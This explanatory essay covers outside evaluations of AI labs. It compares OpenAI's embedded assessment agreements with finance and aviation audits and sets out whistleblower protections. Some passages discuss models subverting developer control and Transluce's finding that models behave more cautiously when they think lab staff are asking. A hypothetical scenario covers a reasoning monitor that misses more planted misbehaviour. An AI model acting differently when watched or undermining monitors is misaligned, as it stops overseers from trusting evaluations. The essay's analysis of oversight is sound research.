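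OpenAI continued to work with METR. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz found this plausible, but noticed that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's promise of 12 September. He praised OpenAI for its choice of evaluators and for doing this voluntarily, but concluded that the terms fell short of what Altman had promised.

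| Evaluator | Access | Choice of questions | Publication | Redaction | Contact with staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models, saved versions from training, training data, test results and monitoring records | Four claims about whether models subvert their developers' control | Two public reports | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not of a finding just because it is unfavourable | Freely with pre-approved staff; with others, only after involving OpenAI |
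| Goodfire | The internal workings of models | Monitoring and debugging training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Findings and lessons as the work goes on | Confidential information | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Saved versions and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets the priorities within that run | Findings | Confidential information | Depends on what the assessment needs |
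| Transluce | A handful of models, selected internal tests, past transcripts and safety case documents | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | A report under its own editorial control, but no results on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Depends on what the assessment needs |

METR has the most freedom to choose its questions. It can look for any kind of misbehaviour in the records of one run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI chose the run, but it picked its largest to date, which is not an obvious choice for a company trying to hide something from an evaluator. There is preliminary agreement on a second METR assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring systems.

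Goodfire's role is the furthest from an audit. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. It could be very useful to internal safety staff who need better tools, but it is less useful to a dissenter who needs someone to contradict a manager. In Goodfire's favour, *The Information* reported that the company had turned down an offer of more than $5 billion from OpenAI because it thought it could do more good as a separate company.

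Transluce published the fullest account of its terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, dated 13 November, describes a six-week pilot that would begin in early December. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

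Transluce said this was not comparable to employee-like access. But it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. If it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can take the dispute to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly.

Its two limits on publication are important. OpenAI can request the removal of "other non-public information", a much broader category than the AI Evaluator Forum wanted to allow. Transluce also can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Apollo had argued that some of the most severe risks arise there. An employee worried about an unreleased model could help Transluce find a serious problem and never see it in the public report.

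The Safety and Security Committee will get the unredacted version. This is better than at Peach Bottom, where the early warnings went privately to executives. But the public won't know what the committee read, so it will be hard to tell whether the committee acted.

Anthropic gave METR employee-like access in October. In early November METR published an assessment of how the company uses AI to speed up its own AI development. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the report raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI without human help. Giving an evaluator access can therefore lead to a report that makes people more worried about the company.

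### What Apollo can do with what an employee says

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They are supposed to find out whether training gives models a reason to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

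Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this "attestation") or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a planned safety check to finish a training run on time. Apollo can ask OpenAI to confirm the account, or look for proof in the dated records of the run. If OpenAI won't confirm the claim and the records are unavailable, Apollo can't publish it, but it can tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something relevant.

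There are good reasons for a rule like this. The engineer may have misunderstood what the other team did or may be repeating gossip, and OpenAI shouldn't have to see a lunchtime remark presented as fact in a public report. A financial auditor wouldn't treat one employee's word as proof either. The right to disclose a refusal also discourages OpenAI from refusing lightly. KPMG damaged Wirecard most by reporting what the company and its partners had failed to provide.

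The rule is riskier for the engineer, because Apollo has to tell OpenAI roughly what it heard when it asks for confirmation. If only two of the employees cleared to talk to Apollo worked on that run, their managers can narrow the source down to those two. This is probably how Arthur Andersen exposed the WorldCom employee in Britain.

Requesting the records of every safety check on several training runs would be safer, but Apollo can do this only if its access covers them. The narrower its access, the more often Apollo must choose between asking OpenAI to confirm a point and dropping it.

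If an employee who hasn't been cleared approaches Apollo, its team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, NPR reported. A dissenter therefore can't use this channel without the company knowing. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that there is a process for getting the company to confirm things they learn informally. These options help evaluators but don't give employees any privacy.

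Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. A researcher's doubts are most likely to be written down and dated in those messages, but letting evaluators read them could make people more careful about what they write.

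Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, defended the programme as giving deep access to "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers ...". A spokesperson added that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that OpenAI expected to deepen these relationships over time. But Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

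### "One part of one model's training"

By early December Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI's announcement had described access to several kinds of evidence, including records of how it had intervened in training and the behaviour its monitors had flagged.

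Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He was also disappointed at what he called an "attempt to influence decision making while discussions are still on-going".

Chen may have a point about the word "initial", because OpenAI had said from the start that Apollo's assessment would have two stages, so access could widen in the second. But Apollo has only four months, and it could learn very little from one part of one model's training about whether models had misbehaved during internal use. Nightingale concluded in a memo that the access "is insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

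Apollo had evidently expected some trouble like this. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, and had said earlier that the pilot's terms didn't meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Chen was right that going public was a way to influence the decision. An evaluator that can't compel access has few other ways to get it, and an OpenAI employee who made the same complaint on social media would take a much bigger risk.

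The talks were still going on when Faisal reported on 5 December. Transluce's six weeks should end around mid-January. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow them with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce has promised to list the requests that OpenAI declined, so its report should help show whether Apollo's experience was unusual.

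## Are AI labs enough like banks, aircraft makers and NASA for the lessons to hold?

Apollo could complain in public about its access to OpenAI's models but had no power to stop OpenAI from using or releasing them. An accounting firm in a similar dispute can refuse to sign the accounts, and the FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft. AI labs also change their products faster than banks or aircraft makers, and far fewer people understand those products. Some of these differences weaken the comparison with older industries, but a few put an AI researcher in a better position than an accountant at WorldCom was.

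### The case for borrowing from finance and aviation

Brundage and colleagues make a detailed case for the comparison. AI labs have legitimate secrets and make claims that only experts can check, so most people can't judge the evidence for themselves. Financial auditors face the same problem, and have shown that outsiders can examine very sensitive records and publish a conclusion without publishing the records. Brundage and colleagues also borrow from finance the practice of testing a company's controls as well as its figures, and the distinction between honest error and fraud.

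One lesson from aviation and nuclear power is that safety depends on the whole organisation. A lab may guard its public model carefully while its staff use a riskier internal one that no auditor has examined. An audit of the public model would then be accurate about that model but misleading about the company.

They propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much an audit can establish. They stress that the costs are very uncertain.

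| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 (moderate) | Months | $1 million or more | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
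| 3 (high) | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

In January 2026 they thought no one had gone beyond level 1. They wanted the most advanced companies to reach level 2 soon, and thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible.

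These levels could help a dissenter. At level 1, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value, so a manager who cites a level 1 report against a safety researcher has fairly weak evidence. At level 2, auditors interview staff from several departments about how the company really makes decisions, which gives the researcher a routine chance to mention a concern. At level 3, they would also read internal messages about safety.

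Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings about financial auditors who depend on a few large clients. Auditors of the most advanced AI companies would also have only a few potential clients. The paper also warns that rigid audit criteria encourage box-ticking, while loose ones let companies shop for a lenient auditor. Power described much the same problem in British hospitals and schools.

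One of the paper's proposed remedies is a body modelled on the PCAOB that would inspect the auditors, although the PCAOB itself lost some of its independence in 2026. Several of the people who wrote the paper work at METR, Apollo or Transluce, which stand to gain from more auditing, but working there also means they know how audits are done.

### Audited against what, and for how long?

Accountants have a standard definition of a material weakness, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there are no agreed criteria detailed enough for auditing advanced AI. They also acknowledge that existing laws mostly require companies to have a safety policy and specify little about what it must achieve. An auditor can check whether a lab followed its own policy, but the policy may be weak. Without a rule on how safe a model must be, the auditor can't easily shift the burden of proof from dissenting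 staff to the manager.

The lack of a standard has some advantages for safety staff at AI labs. Their managers can't end an argument by citing compliance with a rulebook, whereas FAA staff judged that Boeing's handling of MCAS complied with the regulations. Whoever writes the first criteria will also need advice from the people who run the tests, so safety staff may be able to influence the rules that auditors later apply.

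Models also change faster than auditors can work. A lab can replace a safety filter or connect a model to a new tool in an afternoon, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often get days rather than weeks. Apollo and the UK government's institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Thiokol's engineers, by comparison, had evidence about their O-rings from 24 flights.

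This mostly weakens an outside reviewer who visits only once. But it also makes employees more useful, because a reviewer needs someone to explain what changed last week. And a manager who cites a clean report from two months ago has a weaker argument if the model has changed since then.

### Nothing to refuse to sign

The comparison is weakest on enforcement, because an AI lab doesn't need an evaluator's approval and can release a model while the evaluator is still objecting. In finance, Wirecard collapsed within days once EY, which had approved its accounts for years, refused to approve them again.

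An earlier version of California's SB 53, the 2025 law that protects some AI safety staff, might have changed this a little. It provided for outside audits of whether companies followed their own safety plans, but lawmakers removed that provision, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

Two federal proposals would give outsiders more power:

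- A House discussion draft, the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), would have a federal centre license private auditors, set rules on their conflicts of interest and refer problems to the Attorney General. The draft also says that governments may not use information given to the centre to regulate the company it concerns, which could make enforcement awkward.
- A Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also override state AI laws, so depending on its wording, Californian staff could lose some of their protection.

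Until a law like this passes, evaluators have to rely on publicity and pressure from others. Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers and government buyers will demand audits. That may help, but operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant slept on duty despite an insurer's interest in the plant.

### Secrets that are dangerous to share

A bank's records are confidential mainly because they have commercial value and contain customers' details. Some of an AI lab's secrets could also help someone carry out an attack. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator who can retrain a model or study its safety filters may learn how to defeat them. Evaluators who work for several labs may also unintentionally pass one lab's knowledge to another.

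Labs therefore have a better reason than Enron did to limit what outsiders see. But a manager can use the same reason to keep a dissenter away from an evaluator, and people outside the company will struggle to tell a genuine security rule from an excuse. They have that difficulty with OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026.

A lab can undergo a serious audit and still protect its secrets. Charnock and colleagues list precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts, reading rooms on the company's premises and records of every file an auditor opens. Setting these up takes staff time, but a lab preparing to release a model to millions of people can probably spare it. Clear rules about what employees may share would also protect a researcher who follows them.

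### Scarce staff from a small community

AI researchers can often find another job more easily than a WorldCom accountant could. In the speak-up model, this lowers c, the cost of retaliation, and makes them more willing to object. A lab also has more to lose if several of them leave. But as Hirschman warned, people who can leave easily may not stay to argue.

Some AI lab employees risk losing a lot of money if they leave. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Employees whose visas depend on their jobs may find it even harder to leave.

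The shortage affects auditors as well. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* cites Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He says an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Few organisations can recruit such a team, and the obvious candidates work for AI labs or used to.

Evaluators and lab safety staff often know each other, and some people, including two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, have done both jobs. Shared experience helps an evaluator understand a concern that safety staff have only partly explained and know which records to request.

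It also puts the evaluator's independence at risk. Chiodo worries that embedded auditors will get a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks, and then find it hard to criticise their new friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Short and colleagues' results for returning factory auditors are consistent with this worry.

In AI, though, the evaluator may be friends with the dissenters. The evaluator could then be more sympathetic to them than Andersen was to the employee in Britain, but managers may suspect the evaluator of repeating a friend's opinion. The evaluator therefore needs evidence that would persuade someone who knows neither the evaluator nor the friend.

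Money can create a conflict too. Many AI experts own shares in AI labs. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would only require others on the team to disclose theirs. They would also let recent lab employees do narrow technical work on an audit. Stricter rules might leave too few qualified people, but an auditor whose savings depend on a successful launch isn't fully independent, even if they disclose their shares.

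### How far should anyone trust these evaluations?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it. Outsiders can repeat a lab's tests, apply their own methods or supply expertise that the lab lacks, but the lab's own teams know its systems best. The WorldCom case supports this view, since Cooper's team, not KPMG, found the false entries. But the Forum's approach also lets developers choose when to invite assessors and how much to show them.

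Critics think this choice defeats the purpose. In late September 2026, OpenAI signed the White House Accord, in which AI companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called its commitments "morally binding". Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that under a voluntary system a company shares what it wants and hides the rest. He helps AI whistleblowers, so he sees many of the worst cases. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident embarrassed OpenAI despite the limits on its evidence, which suggests that Koch slightly overstates the problem.

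An audit of an AI system may be unreliable even when the company hides nothing. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, called the science of evaluation "too nascent" to certify a system as safe. Methods have improved since then, but models have also become better at recognising tests. In August 2026 Transluce reported that leading models answered the same tasks somewhat differently depending on who they thought was asking. They tended to be more cautious and reason at greater length when they thought the user worked at an AI lab.

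The average effect was small, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the newer models' reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the person. An evaluator using an employee's account might therefore see more cautious behaviour than the public does. Chiodo wants auditors to sample models' behaviour when the models haven't detected a test. Steinhardt doubts that sampling is enough, because it can't reveal problems that haven't happened yet.

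These doubts matter less to a dissenter than to a government that wants a certificate of safety. A dissenter usually needs an outsider to check one thing, such as whether the lab ran a test properly, and evaluators are much better at that than at proving a model safe.

### What the law protects

Accountants at listed American companies have had federal protection against retaliation since 2002. As of August 2026, Congress was still considering a similar law for AI staff. The strongest proposal, according to Sayidali and colleagues, is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025.

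| | Accountants (Sarbanes-Oxley) | AI staff in California (SB 53 and older state law) | AI staff under Grassley's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can report | Suspected fraud or breaches of SEC rules | Breaches of the law; some safety staff can also report catastrophic dangers | Breaches of federal law involving AI; failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" |
| Whom they can tell | A federal agency, Congress, a supervisor or someone "working for the employer" who can investigate | Government authorities, a superior or a colleague who can investigate | Regulators, police, Congress, a supervisor or a colleague who can investigate |
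| Does it name private auditors or evaluators? | No | No | No |
| What they can win | Their job back, with back pay | A court order and probably damages | Their job back, double back pay and damages |

SB 53 protects whistleblowers who report a danger that isn't illegal only if it comes from a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that, read literally, a risk of 49 deaths wouldn't count. The law also doesn't protect contractors, whom labs often hire for safety testing.

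California can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, which won't deter one with more than $500 million in revenue. The threat of a lawsuit might. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) tells employers that staff can seek damages and legal fees, but Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* says the remedies are unclear and long court cases are likely.

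Grassley's bill would be broader, since it covers contractors and has no threshold of 50 deaths. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) proposes amending it so that courts would presume retaliation if an employer punished someone within 90 days of a report, unless the employer could show otherwise. The amendments would also bar employers from using an employee's immigration status to retaliate.

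In the European Union, the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Unlike SB 53, the directive also protects their family members, as LawAI notes. It covers reports to the employer, to public authorities and, in limited circumstances, to the public, so it is again unclear whether reports to a private evaluator are protected. The EU's Code of Practice for AI developers calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access, but that provision doesn't specify what employees may tell them.

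AI staff are in much the same position as an accountant who talks to the audit partner, but with less legal protection. They might argue that an embedded evaluator works for their employer, but that would be harder to argue if the evaluator takes no payment in order to stay independent. In California, staff are safer talking to a government evaluator, because SB 53 protects reports to a "federal authority". SB 53 doesn't protect the evaluators themselves from retaliation either.

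### One concern, three kinds of reviewer

Suppose a lab uses an automated monitor to read its models' reasoning and flag misbehaviour. A researcher tests the monitor by planting examples of bad behaviour. The monitor catches 90% of them with the old model but only 60% with the new one. The release is three weeks away, and the researcher wants to delay it.

The managers disagree. In ordinary use, the monitor flagged 180 incidents per 100,000 tasks with the old model and only 60 with the new one, so they think the new model is much safer. The researcher replies that the monitor is missing more:

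| | Flagged | Share caught | Estimated total | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 180 | 90% | 200 | 20 |
| New model, according to the researcher | 60 | 60% | 100 | 40 |
| New model, according to the managers | 60 | 90% | 67 | 7 |

The managers say the planted examples are unrealistic and the monitor still catches 90% of real incidents. Either side could be right. Someone could learn more by reading a random sample of the transcripts the monitor didn't flag, but incidents are so rare that the sample would have to be large.

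A hired tester probably won't hear about any of this. The managers want it to find out whether the new model can help with cyberattacks, and nobody has asked it about the monitor. It may never see the old model's results, and without them it can't tell that anything has got worse. It reports no serious problem with cyberattacks, and a manager mentions the clean report at the next meeting.

Even if the tester noticed something, it might not be free to tell anyone outside the lab. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract excerpts that require testers to get written approval before publishing and treat results from unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI said it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy and never makes payment depend on the results.

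A hired reviewer can do better if someone commissions the right review. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, it asked outsiders to criticise its method for estimating the worst harm the models could do. It changed the method in response and gave reasons for the suggestions it rejected. A similar review of the monitor might settle the researcher's dispute, but a manager or a board committee would have to ask for it.

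If the lab is in California and its published safety framework promises effective monitoring, the researcher can also report a suspected breach of that promise to the state's Attorney General with legal protection. Without such a promise, they would need reasonable cause to believe the weaker monitor creates a catastrophic danger, which is much harder to show from a test result.

**An embedded evaluator** has a better chance of hearing the concern in time. If the agreement covers monitoring, the evaluator can ask for the planted-test results for every recent model, a routine request that needn't reveal who is worried. It can then sample the unflagged transcripts and take the results to the board's safety committee. The managers may still release the model on schedule, and the evaluator's report may come out months later with parts missing, but the committee would know that the lab's staff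 disagreed.

The researcher is safer if the evaluator always asks for these results, because a first request about a monitor that only three people work on would expose the researcher. If the agreement covers only part of one model's training, the evaluator may not be able to compare the two models at all.

**A reviewer whose consent the lab needs** would change the argument most. Suppose the rules require the monitor to catch 80% of planted examples before a release. If it catches fewer, the managers have to improve it, show that the test is unrealistic or ask for a waiver that names the person accepting the risk. Lund complained that on the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol had to prove the boosters weren't ready. The lab's safety staff would not have to prove the equivalent about a release.

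The researcher's job might also get harder. Managers have a reason to manipulate a test that can delay a launch, and they may press the researcher to plant examples that the monitor can easily catch. They will also know whose result is holding up the release. If the researcher is wrong about the test, the lab needlessly loses weeks to its competitors.

The timing of the consent also matters. If the lab's staff have used the new model for two months before the reviewer sees it, the monitor may already have missed the incidents that worried the researcher.
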